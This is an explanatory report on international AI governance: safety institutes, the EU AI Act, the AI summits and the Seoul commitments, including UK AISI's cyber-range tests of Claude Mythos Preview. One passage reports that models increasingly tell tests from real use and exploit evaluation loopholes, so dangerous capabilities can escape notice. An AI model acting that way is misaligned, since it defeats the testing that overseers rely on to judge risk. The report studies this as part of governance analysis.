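# AI safety institutes, the EU AI Act and the AI summits: do they form one international regime?

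## The three parts, and what would make them one regime

International texts on artificial intelligence go back at least to the principles that the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich states, adopted in 2019. Since 2023 governments have built three kinds of institution that deal with frontier models, the most capable general AI models of their time: AI safety institutes, which are state bodies that test AI models; the European Union's AI Act, which is a law; and a series of international AI summits. All three deal with the same models and much the same handful of companies, but each came out of a different decision and has its own members and powers. Scholars disagree over whether the result is an international regime, and part of the disagreement is about what "regime" means.

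### What each part is

An AI safety institute is a government body that studies and tests advanced AI models. Britain founded its institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in 2025; the American one has been called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) since June 2025. Typically, a developer gives the institute access to a model, in some cases before release (pre-deployment testing). Staff measure what the model can do in areas where misuse would be serious, such as computer intrusion or biological weapons, and try to get around the developer's safeguards. The developer receives the findings, and the institute publishes some of them. Institutes usually have no regulatory power, so they cannot demand a model from an unwilling company or stop the release of one that tests badly. In November 2024 several institutes founded an international network to compare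 their methods. Since December 2025 it has been called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, or NAAIMES ("the Network" for short).

The AI Act, by contrast, is a "regulation" in the technical sense of EU law. As Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2026) explain in *What Does AI Success Look Like?*, this means it takes effect in every member state without further national legislation, under Article 288 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. It binds private companies as well as governments, and individuals can rely on it in ordinary courts. The Act also applies to providers outside the Union when their systems affect people inside it. Its rules for uses of AI depend on risk, ranging from bans on a few uses, such as social scoring, to no special duties. Separate duties apply to general-purpose AI models, which can do many distinct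 tasks, with extra duties for the most capable, which the Act treats as carrying "systemic risk". The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the providers of these models.

An AI summit is a meeting of government leaders, ministers and company executives. The host country convenes it and largely sets the agenda. The series began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023 and went on to Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. A summit cannot make law, but it can produce a declaration that governments sign and collect promises from companies, as Seoul did in May 2024 with the Frontier AI Safety Commitments (the Seoul commitments). It also gives governments an occasion and a deadline for announcing what they will do at home. The series has no permanent secretariat, so whether anyone returns to the previous summit's text depends a good deal on the next host.

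*World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough measure of how much institutional structure each part has. It scores fifteen international AI instruments from zero to five, with one point each for a published charter, a secretariat, a budget of its own, voting rules and a settled list of members. The AI Act scored five, the Network three, and the Bletchley and Seoul summits two each. Comparing the Act with a summit is somewhat awkward, because a law's score reflects the apparatus that implements it. The scores also don't measure compliance.

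### Binding rules, voluntary commitments and political declarations

A binding rule creates a legal duty to comply, even for those who no longer want to, and a court or regulator can find that they have not. The AI Act binds companies in the EU market directly. A treaty takes longer, because it binds only the states that ratify it. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with more members than the EU, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Eighteen countries and the EU signed, but as Golpayegani and colleagues point out, none of them had ratified it by March 2026.

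A voluntary commitment is a promise an organisation makes about its own conduct without being legally required to. The Seoul commitments are the main example in AI. A company that signs such a commitment has considerable freedom to interpret it and can withdraw at the risk of some embarrassment. A specific promise can still be useful because it gives outsiders a standard for judging the company's behaviour, which a vague law may not do.

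A political declaration is a text in which governments, sometimes with others, state a shared view or intention. Examples include the OECD principles and the recommendation on AI ethics from UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture. Golpayegani and colleagues describe both as political commitments with no legal force. Both address governments, though the UNESCO text also offers ethical guidance to companies. UNESCO's recommendation has the support of 193 countries, far more than any binding instrument on AI.

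Real documents mix these forms. On 9 November 2026 nine heads of state or government and nine companies signed a text that the French presidency published as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026) and the Dutch government as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026). Developers "commit" to disclose the capabilities and known risks of their models and to build in ways to shut them down, but they only "acknowledge" the risk that others will remove a model's safeguards. They support independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The Call leaves oversight to national authorities and sets no consequences for breaking a commitment. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reported that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the Call lacks teeth.

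Voluntary documents can also gain legal weight when a law refers to them. No company has to sign the EU's Code of Practice of July 2025, for example, but a signatory can use it to show that it meets binding duties under the Act.

### Regime and regime complex

The usual definition of an international regime comes from the political scientist Stephen Krasner's *Structural Causes and Regime Consequences* (1982). It defines regimes as principles, norms, rules and decision-making procedures, implicit or explicit, on which actors' expectations converge in a given area. Principles are beliefs about facts, causes and what is right. In AI, one would be the belief that a sufficiently capable model could cause large-scale harm. Norms are standards of behaviour in the form of rights and obligations, and one could be that developers owe the public some outside testing. Rules are specific requirements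 or prohibitions, which could include a deadline for reporting a serious incident. Decision-making procedures are the prevailing ways of making and carrying out collective choices, which could include an agreed way of deciding which models the deadline covers.

Since a regime can be implicit, the lack of a world treaty on AI does not rule one out. The hardest part of the definition to meet is convergence. A text with thirty signatories is not a regime if they do not expect one another to act on it. Krasner also distinguished regimes from agreements, which are often one-off deals; regimes exist to make such deals easier to reach. He took an example from Robert Jervis, another scholar of international politics, about the limits that the warring sides observed in Korea, such as not bombing each other's sanctuaries. Jervis did not count these limits as a regime, because they rested on short-term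 interest and ended when interests changed. A company that lets an institute test its models only while the tests are useful to the company may be in a similar position.

In the volume that Krasner introduced, Susan Strange argued against the concept of a regime. She said it obscures the power and interests that drive events, and that arrangements called regimes collapse easily when either shifts. Her objection has some force in AI, where a new government can rename and redirect an institute within months.

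Krasner's definition suits an area with one set of rules. For areas with several, Raustiala and Victor (2004), in *The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources*, introduced the term "regime complex": an array of partially overlapping institutions that govern one issue area and have no agreed hierarchy for settling conflicts between their rules. They found five separate regimes covering the ownership of seeds, plant extracts and the genes in them. A 1961 convention gave plant breeders property rights over the varieties they developed. In 1983 the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization adopted a non-binding undertaking that declared all such resources, including bred varieties, a common heritage open to everyone, though eight industrialised countries entered reservations. The biodiversity convention of 1992 then treated wild plant resources as the property of states, while world trade rules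 required countries to protect new varieties through patents or a special system. Agriculture ministries dominated one forum, environment ministries another and trade negotiators a third, and nobody had the authority to decide which rules prevailed. Governments took their demands to the forum where they thought they were most likely to succeed. The regimes still influenced one another, and by 1991 the Food and Agriculture Organization had adopted language on state ownership almost identical to that in the draft biodiversity convention.

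Keohane and Victor (2011), in *The Regime Complex for Climate Change*, applied the idea to climate policy, where they found a "loosely-coupled set of specific regimes" rather than an integrated one. Their 2010 draft of the article sets out a scale that is also useful beyond climate. It runs from fully integrated institutions with comprehensive, hierarchical rules to fragmented collections of institutions with no core and weak links, or none. Regime complexes lie in between, with parts that connect but no overall architecture to order them. In the draft, they predict full integration only where nearly all the most powerful actors have similar enough interests across a broad area.

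Keohane and Victor think a regime complex can adapt better than a single regime when uncertainty is high and governments differ in what they are willing to do. But in their January 2010 discussion paper, also on climate, they warn that dispersed institutions can end in chaos and gridlock. They propose six criteria for judging such institutions: coherence, accountability, effectiveness, determinacy, sustainability and epistemic quality (roughly, whether the rules fit the science and can change with it). The climate arrangements of the time ranked low on all six.

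The term "regime complex" fits AI less well than it fits seeds. Each of Raustiala and Victor's component regimes is based on an explicit international agreement, whereas a safety institute is based on a national decision and the AI Act on the EU's own treaties. Guey and colleagues still call the field a regime complex because, they say, that is now the standard description. Using the term doesn't establish how the parts are linked, so each link still needs to be checked.

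### Four questions and a test of connection

Four questions bring these definitions down to particular cases.

1. Who takes part? The answer includes the states and companies that stay out, and some absences matter more than others: a text on frontier models without the countries that host their developers covers little. Entry rules differ as well. In the coding by Guey and colleagues, the Network admits members by shared values, the AI Act is regional, and the summits are clubs.
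2. What is required? A requirement has to be specific enough that an outsider could tell when someone had broken it.
3. Who checks? It may be the company itself, an outside body that works with the company's consent, or an authority that can compel answers.
4. What follows a breach? Possible answers run from fines through exclusion and public criticism to nothing at all.

For this last question, how the violator reacts matters as well as the penalty. Krasner contrasted spies who work under diplomatic cover with the seizure of American diplomats in Iran by groups acting with their government's approval. The spies weaken the basic norm but leave it in place because they hide what they do, whereas Iran's open defiance challenged the norm itself. Similarly, a developer that conceals a skipped test and one that announces it will no longer accept tests both depart from the same practice, but only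 the second disputes that the practice should exist.

The four questions describe each part on its own. Whether the parts belong together depends on a test of connection, which is whether one part uses what another produces. Examples of use would be the AI Office relying on an institute's test results to supervise a company, or a legislature turning a summit promise into a legal duty. Shared guest lists would not count, and a mention counts for little. The Paris Call mentions the Seoul commitments and the Network, but not the AI Act. Its mention of the Network would become use if the Network's methods became the basis of the common evaluation framework that the signatories promise.

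The test follows from Keohane and Victor's scale. If the parts rarely draw on one another, they are separate institutions that share a subject. If they often do so but have no agreed order of authority, they form a regime complex. To be one regime, they would also need shared principles and norms, in Krasner's sense, and an accepted way to decide which rule prevails when two conflict.

### Main events, 2023 to November 2026

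| Date | Event | Part |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Bletchley Park summit; Britain and the United States announce AI safety institutes | Summits, institutes |
| May 2024 | Seoul summit; companies make the Seoul commitments | Summits |
| August 2024 | The EU AI Act enters into force | EU law |
| September 2024 | The Council of Europe opens its AI convention for signature | Other forum |
| November 2024 | Institutes found the Network | Institutes |
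| February 2025 | Paris summit; Britain renames its institute the AI Security Institute | Summits, institutes |
| June 2025 | The American institute becomes CAISI | Institutes |
| July 2025 | The EU's Code of Practice appears | EU law |
| July 2025 | China proposes a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization | Other forum |
| August 2025 | The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models begin to apply | EU law |
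| December 2025 | The Network takes the name NAAIMES | Institutes |
| February 2026 | New Delhi summit | Summits |
| August 2026 | The European Commission's powers to enforce the duties for general-purpose models begin | EU law |
| 23 September 2026 | The UN Security Council meets on AI | Other forum |
| 9 November 2026 | Nine leaders and nine companies sign the Paris Call | Other forum |

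## Bletchley Park and Seoul, 2023 and 2024: summits that created institutes

On 1 and 2 November 2023 the British government hosted representatives of 28 countries and the European Union at Bletchley Park to discuss the risks of frontier models. In May 2024 Britain and South Korea held a follow-up, the AI Seoul Summit, where leaders met online. Neither summit could bind anyone. Yet by the end of 2024 Britain and the United States had safety institutes, several institutes had founded the Network, and a scientific report on AI risk had a chair, a secretariat and a panel of government nominees. The institutes and the Network came more from a small group within the Bletchley summit than from its famous declaration.

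### Bletchley Park: a declaration and a smaller second day

Both China and the United States signed the Bletchley Declaration. In the *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), Rishi Sunak argued that a serious safety strategy had to begin with all the leading AI powers, and he pointed out that all of them had signed.

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) is short and mostly descriptive. It warns of the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". Its signatories were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and they thought the dangers were hard to predict because nobody fully understood what frontier models could do.

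The signatories made modest commitments. They agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop their own policies, which might differ by country. They held developers of unusually powerful systems particularly responsible for safety and encouraged them to be open about how they measure and reduce dangerous capabilities. They also resolved to support an inclusive international network of safety research and to meet again in 2024. Apart from the next meeting, an outsider would struggle to identify a commitment that a government could be shown to have broken.

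The second day's session was smaller and more practical. Ten countries and the EU took part, along with executives from nine AI companies. China was absent. The chair's summary, *Safety Testing* (UK government, 2023), records that governments accepted a growing role in seeing that outside bodies evaluate frontier models developed in their countries, both before and after release. They planned to share the results, when it was safe to do so, with other countries where the models would be used. They also planned to exchange staff and work towards common testing methods and, in time, common standards.

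### Two institutes in one week

Britain presented its AI Safety Institute as its own contribution to this work. According to *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* (UK government), the institute was a permanent version of the Frontier AI Taskforce, a government team that had spent four months learning to evaluate frontier models, and kept its chair, Ian Hogarth. The institute's first job was to prepare testing procedures for the powerful models, including open-source ones, that companies expected to release in 2024. The government wanted to stop developers from "marking their own homework".

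The American institute also had a domestic origin. In *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2023), the department placed it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology and tied it to an executive order on AI that President Biden had signed the same week. The institute would help develop standards for testing models and authenticating AI-generated content, and provide test environments for researchers.

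Crediting Bletchley Park with creating the institutes slightly overstates its role, because Britain already had the staff and the United States already had the executive order. The summit gave both governments a deadline for announcing their institutes and linked the institutes from the start. Britain declared partnerships with the American institute and with Singapore's government on the day its institute opened, and Gina Raimondo, the American commerce secretary, promised that the British and American institutes would work "in lockstep".

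### The Seoul statement of intent

The plan for the Network came from the same ten countries and the EU that had met on the second day at Bletchley. On 21 May 2024 their leaders agreed the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (UK government, 2024), an annex to the summit's main declaration. They praised the new institutes and listed things that governments might do together, such as exchanging information about models, monitoring incidents, and building evaluations and data sets. They wanted their technical methods to be "interoperable", meaning roughly that testers in one country should be able to understand another country's results. The last paragraph announces a shared ambition to develop an international network among "key partners", which several institutes founded six months later.

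The signatories of the Bletchley Declaration, including China, had promised an inclusive research network, but the network that governments built had fewer partners than this implied and grew out of a meeting that China did not attend. On a scale from zero for a closed club to one for universal membership, Guey and colleagues put the Bletchley summit at 0.60 and the Network at 0.25.

On the second day in Seoul, ministers from a larger group of 27 nations agreed to develop shared thresholds for when a model's capabilities would pose severe risks without adequate safeguards, according to *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (UK government). Companies had accepted a related task, with a deadline, the day before.

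### The Seoul commitments, clause by clause

In the preamble to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, the companies promise to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The eight numbered clauses that follow set out what a company has to do and what the framework should explain. AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies, holds the full text as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA, 2024).

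| Clause | What the company promises | What the wording leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| I | Assess risks across a model's life, including before release | Assessment before and during training, and use of outside evaluations, only "as appropriate" |
| II | Set thresholds beyond which severe risks would be intolerable unless mitigated; explain them with examples | Home governments give input "as appropriate" |
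| III | Explain how safeguards, including security for unreleased model weights, will keep risks within the thresholds | The choice of safeguards |
| IV | Set out what happens if a model reaches a threshold; in the extreme, do not develop or deploy it | The company itself judges the remaining risk |
| V | Keep investing in the ability to do all this | No minimum amount |
| VI | Assign roles, responsibilities and resources inside the company | No outside oversight |
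| VII | Report publicly on implementation | Exceptions for information that would increase risk or expose commercial secrets disproportionately |
| VIII | Explain how outsiders help to assess risks and the company's adherence | Outsiders take part "if at all" |

Clauses II and IV matter most. Suppose a developer decides that releasing a model that could guide an untrained person through making a dangerous pathogen would be intolerable without strong safeguards. If tests show that a new model can do this, the developer adds filters, tightens access and estimates the remaining risk. It can go ahead if the estimate falls below the threshold. If no available safeguard brings the risk below it, the developer has promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

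That is a strong promise for a voluntary text, and it applies to training as well as release. But the developer makes every judgement, from where to set the threshold to whether a filter has worked. A note to the commitments adds that it should be possible to assess whether a company has crossed its thresholds, though it names no assessor.

### Who signed, and who published on time

Sixteen companies signed at first, according to *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (UK government). Nine were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China. On 7 February 2025, days before the deadline, MLex (2025) reported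 that Nvidia, Magic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.ai had also signed, bringing the total to twenty.

DeepSeek, the best-known Chinese developer, was not among them, but it did make comparable promises at home. METR, a non-profit that researches the risks of frontier models, keeps an index of company documents called *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The index points to a Carnegie Endowment article on how China's own AI Safety Commitments mirror the Seoul text.

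The count of published frameworks also comes from METR. An early edition of its comparison of company policies found three that contained the main elements of the Seoul text: Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The other signatories all still had something to write. METR (2025) examined nine more policies in March 2025 and noted similar documents from other companies, such as IBM and Samsung. If all of these came from signatories, about fourteen of the twenty had published something within roughly a month of the Paris summit. Slightly fewer may have met the deadline itself.

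### The International AI Safety Report

The other lasting product of Bletchley Park is a scientific report. A week before the summit, Sunak had proposed a global expert panel inspired by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate science. The governments agreed to support a report, and Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist in Montreal, to chair it. Under the terms in *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (UK government, 2023), the report would summarise existing research on frontier models without recommending policy or regulation, and Britain would provide the secretariat.

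*International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (Bengio, 2024) came out in May 2024, in time for the Seoul summit. The first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), followed in January 2025, ahead of the Paris summit. Its advisory panel had nominees from 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD. They were a mix of academics and officials, including Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences for China and Juha Heikkilä of the AI Office for the EU. Because the field was moving too fast for a yearly report, two shorter updates followed in 2025. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) covered new capabilities in October, and Bengio and colleagues covered safeguards and risk management in November.

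The second full edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), appeared in February 2026, shortly before the New Delhi summit. Bengio led a team of more than 30 people, with Stephen Clare, an independent researcher, and Carina Prunkl of the French research institute Inria as lead writers. UK AISI and Mila, Bengio's institute in Quebec, supplied the secretariat. The government nominees gave only technical feedback. Companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI also reviewed the draft, but the writers had full discretion over the content.

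This edition concentrates on risks at the frontier of AI. Bengio and colleagues dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, partly to avoid duplicating the work of a new UN scientific panel.

The rule against recommendations probably helps explain why governments with very different policies have nominated experts to the same panel. They can accept a finding without accepting anyone's remedy, but they can also welcome the report and change nothing. Still, not every government has stayed. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, 2026) lists 29 nominating nations, one fewer than in November 2025. The published list includes every country that agreed at Bletchley Park to support the report except the United States, where most of the companies whose models the report describes are based.

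Bengio and colleagues reported in 2026 that reliable testing before release has become harder, because models more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. Dangerous capabilities could therefore escape notice. The thresholds in the Seoul commitments depend on tests to show whether a model has crossed them, so the commitments' central mechanism may be weaker now than when the companies signed.

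### Small and narrow, with no checker

People who liked these two summits often credit their focus. Tom Lue of Google DeepMind said the Seoul commitments demonstrated "the value of focused international Safety Summits". This view has some support. Both meetings concentrated on one class of model and a few severe risks, which let participants discuss specific tasks such as testing, and the working institutions came from the smaller sessions.

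The summits' narrow agenda seems to explain their results better than the small number of participants does. Twenty-eight countries, including rivals, agreed on a text about frontier risk, and companies from six countries accepted the same eight clauses. Small numbers seem to have mattered mainly for the Network, where they meant leaving China out. It is also unclear how much the format contributed in either case. The eleven participants in the second-day session were already inclined to cooperate, and Britain had begun building its testing team months earlier, so a different kind of meeting among the same governments might have worked as well.

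The main objection is that nobody had the job of checking the promises. At Bletchley Park the companies promised so little that a checker would have had little to enforce. The summary of the second-day session records that companies recognised the importance of collaborating on tests, but it contains no commitment by any company to hand over a model by a given date.

Seoul was partly better in this respect. Anyone can see whether a company has published a framework, and most of the signatories did. Ben Garfinkel of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group, expected the commitments to help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough, and METR's comparisons do roughly that. Companies also seem to use the logic of thresholds. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule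 out that the models would meaningfully help novices trying to make biological weapons. But this doesn't show that Seoul caused the behaviour, since three of the leading developers had frameworks before the deadline pushed others to write them.

The objection is much stronger against clause IV. Only the company knows whether its tests were thorough or its estimate of the remaining risk was honest, and clause VIII allows it to exclude outsiders entirely. Some supporters accepted this limitation when the commitments appeared. Bengio welcomed them but said they would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures", and Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, called them a foundation for domestic regulation.

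### Where the commitments stand

The list of signatories last changed in February 2025, according to the UK government's page on the commitments. Companies have kept writing frameworks, and Bengio and colleagues count twelve that published or updated one in 2025. Doing so remains mostly voluntary, though the EU has since drawn on the same idea in its rules for general-purpose models.

The promise to stop has fared worse. In February 2026 Anthropic comprehensively rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, one of the three early frameworks. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development when it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. The newsletter Transformer covered the change in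 *The end of voluntary pauses*.

This is hard to reconcile with clause IV, which contains no exception for competition, but it may still comply with the letter of the commitments. The preamble describes clauses I to VIII as the companies' "approaches" to three broad outcomes and lets companies change those approaches if they publicly explain why. On that reading, even the promise not to develop a dangerous model was open to revision from the day the companies signed. Nobody has the authority under the text to decide whether the revised policy still achieves the first outcome, managing risks "effectively".

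Anthropic made the change openly, which in Krasner's terms challenges a norm more seriously than quietly skipping a test. The reasoning behind the company's condition applies to every signatory, since a developer that stops alone may hand the lead to a less careful one. Pausing would then depend on what competitors are doing, and the Seoul commitments give companies no agreed way to find out.

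## The British and American institutes: testing with the developers' consent

The Seoul commitments let each developer judge its own models. The British and American institutes provide the closest thing to an outside check. They run their own tests on the leading companies' models, often before release, but they need each company's consent. UK AISI has also depended on the US government not objecting, because most of the models it wants to test come from American companies.

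### From agreement to report

British access goes back to May 2023, six months before the institute existed, when Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street. According to TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), they agreed to let government experts test their newest models early. The American institute made its first agreements in 2024, with OpenAI and Anthropic. In May 2026 both companies renegotiated their terms, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed up too. Tom's Hardware reported in *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* that every major American developer of frontier models was then taking part.

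The version of a model that customers use often refuses dangerous requests, so a test of it mixes up what the model can do with how well its safeguards work. To separate the two, developers frequently give CAISI versions with reduced or no safeguards, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published by CAISI's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The agreements also allow tests in classified settings and after release. Experts from other parts of the US government can take part, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, which CAISI convenes.

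UK AISI and CAISI both test for severe misuse, and UK AISI also studies whether developers could lose control of a model. The developer decides what to do about the findings, and NIST describes one purpose of its agreements as "driving voluntary product improvements".

No general rule obliges anyone to publish the results. Some findings appear in a system card, the document in which a company describes a new model's tests and risks, and an institute may publish others itself. By January 2025 UK AISI had tested 16 models, but TIME found that it seldom released results or revealed whether companies had acted on them. It makes sense to withhold some details, since a full account of a weak safeguard would help attackers. But the secrecy usually prevents outsiders from knowing whether a bad result changed anything.

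### Claude Mythos Preview, April and May 2026

UK AISI's work on Claude Mythos Preview is unusually well documented. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026, and people disagreed about how dangerous its hacking skills were. The institute had early access, and the law firm Stephenson Harwood, in *That Mythos moment*, describes its task as finding out whether the model was a real step change and where the risk lay. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* drew on tests the institute had been running and making harder since 2023.

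One set of tests used "capture-the-flag" challenges, in which the solver must exploit a flaw in a small system to retrieve hidden text. UK AISI told Help Net Security that Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of the expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025 (*Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits*).

The harder test was a simulated attack on a company network, which the institute named "The Last Ones". It has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full control of the network, and UK AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it. It averaged 22 steps per attempt, against about 16 for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, according to UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It's Hyped Up to Be?*

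In May AISI reported on a newer checkpoint (saved version) of the same model, on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and on a second simulated network, "Cooling Tower", that no model had completed before.

| Model | "The Last Ones" | "Cooling Tower" |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 attempts | No completion |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 attempts | 3 of 10 attempts |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 attempts | No completion |

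Ten attempts is a small sample. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally capable, the probability of a gap at least as wide as three against six would be about 0.37 by Fisher's exact test. The first completions of "Cooling Tower" are better evidence that the newer version had improved.

The conditions also favoured the attacker. The simulated networks had no active defenders or security monitoring, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*, and the intruder already had a way in when the attacks started. The results support the claim that the model could take over a small, poorly protected network when instructed to, but they are much weaker evidence that it could take over a well-defended one.

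UK AISI also concluded from the May results that a model's abilities can jump without a new release. A test done before launch covers only one version of a model and may be out of date within weeks, which is a reason for institutes to keep their access after release.

Anthropic had no legal duty to act on these results, but developers do use UK AISI's findings. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models both list multiple vulnerabilities that UK AISI found, according to Transformer's July 2026 article *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

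The US Commerce Department, rather than an institute, took the strongest government action on Anthropic's models when it imposed export controls on Mythos and Fable in 2026. Transformer reported that CAISI seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, but that its evaluations had little influence. The outcome depended on a contest among White House officials, cabinet members and business leaders.

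### Budget, staff and powers

| | UK AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | Roughly six to eight times CAISI's | $10 million a year, plus a $10 million loan over two years |
| Staff | More than three times CAISI's | A small team with strong technical skills |
| Legal basis | Part of a government department; no power to compel access | Part of NIST; no law sets out its tasks |
| Mandate | Research and tests on serious AI risks; advice across government | Industry's main contact in the US government; voluntary standards and tests for national security |
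| Publications | Some evaluations, and open-source testing software | No model assessments since June 2026; some guidance |

Estimates of the budget gap vary. In July 2026 Transformer put CAISI's funding for the year at about $15 million, including half of the loan, and UK AISI's at almost six times as much. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) counted only CAISI's yearly $10 million and put it at about one-eighth of the British figure. By either estimate, UK AISI has roughly $80 million to $90 million a year.

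CAISI does not lack expertise. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead alignment work at OpenAI, and it had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. Even so, Transformer found no vulnerabilities credited to CAISI in the OpenAI and Anthropic documents that credit UK AISI with several. The comparison may be a little unfair, since findings from classified tests might never be published.

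UK AISI also has better routes into government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI, and it works with the National Cyber Security Centre. These links give its results some influence on policy, but no power over companies. Its software, Inspect, has spread further. Several other national institutes and independent evaluators in the United States use it, which is a small but clear case of institutions using what another has produced.

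### What changed with the names

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The government said the institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, including crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, and that a new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office. It said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The main tests changed less than one might expect from the new name, because UK AISI was already working on biological, chemical and cyber risks.

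The American change, in June 2025, went further on paper. An early draft kept "safety" in the name and left the responsibilities largely the same, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025), but the final name dropped the word. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick promised a place where companies could have a model checked, and added that "we're not going to regulate it". The centre's new task list, reproduced in ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, includes guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and ensuring US dominance of international AI standards.

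The testing continued. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, welcomed the change as a continuation of the institute's core mission, and a year later Tom's Hardware reported that the centre's function was largely the same. The centre's international role changed more. In 2023 the American government promised to work "in lockstep" with Britain. Since 2025 the centre has also had the job of resisting other countries' rules, which makes it harder to see the institutes as sharing norms in Krasner's sense.

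In autumn 2026 CAISI was renamed again, becoming the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after President Trump ordered the executive branch to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Only the wording seems to have changed this time. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the same role as before, with "SI systems" in place of "AI systems". Guidance to the Marine Corps under the same order defines the new term to cover the same technologies as the old one, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026).

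### CAISI at the end of 2026

In April the White House removed CAISI's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned a few months later, and the head of NIST is now also acting director. In May the Commerce Department removed a section about the newest testing agreements from its website without explanation. In June, Transformer reported, the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments. In August members of Congress began asking why.

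The centre still does some public work. NIST has announced the centre's guidance on preparing for incidents while training and evaluating models. The centre also has a role in a voluntary framework for testing frontier models, which the White House completed on 3 August. Wang's *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (2026) noted that the government had disclosed neither the text nor the testing metrics. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) found that the framework was still unpublished in September.

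CAISI has moved closer to the White House. In October the administration planned to transfer three senior CAISI officials there, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. By November, former officials had told the Associated Press that the administration had asked staff to report informally to a White House office.

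Critics of the arrangement fear that the White House could alter or mute findings to suit the industry. Its defenders hope it will bring CAISI more prominence and money. The defenders have a point, because CAISI's experts had little say over Mythos and Fable while they were in the Commerce Department. But as long as the assessments stay secret, outsiders cannot tell whether the experts are influencing decisions or merely helping to justify them.

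A bill in the House of Representatives, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would write CAISI's tasks into law and raise its funding to $20 million. This would protect the centre from a hostile administration better than its present status does, though Transformer's account suggests that the bill would mostly let it continue its current work. New York launched its own state testing programme in November. Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* notes that the programme can study only what companies disclose publicly.

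### The British-American agreement of 2024

In April 2024 Britain and the United States signed a memorandum of understanding on testing frontier models together. It led to at least one early result, a joint evaluation of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet by the two countries' institutes, according to EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute* (2025), a page on an online wiki.

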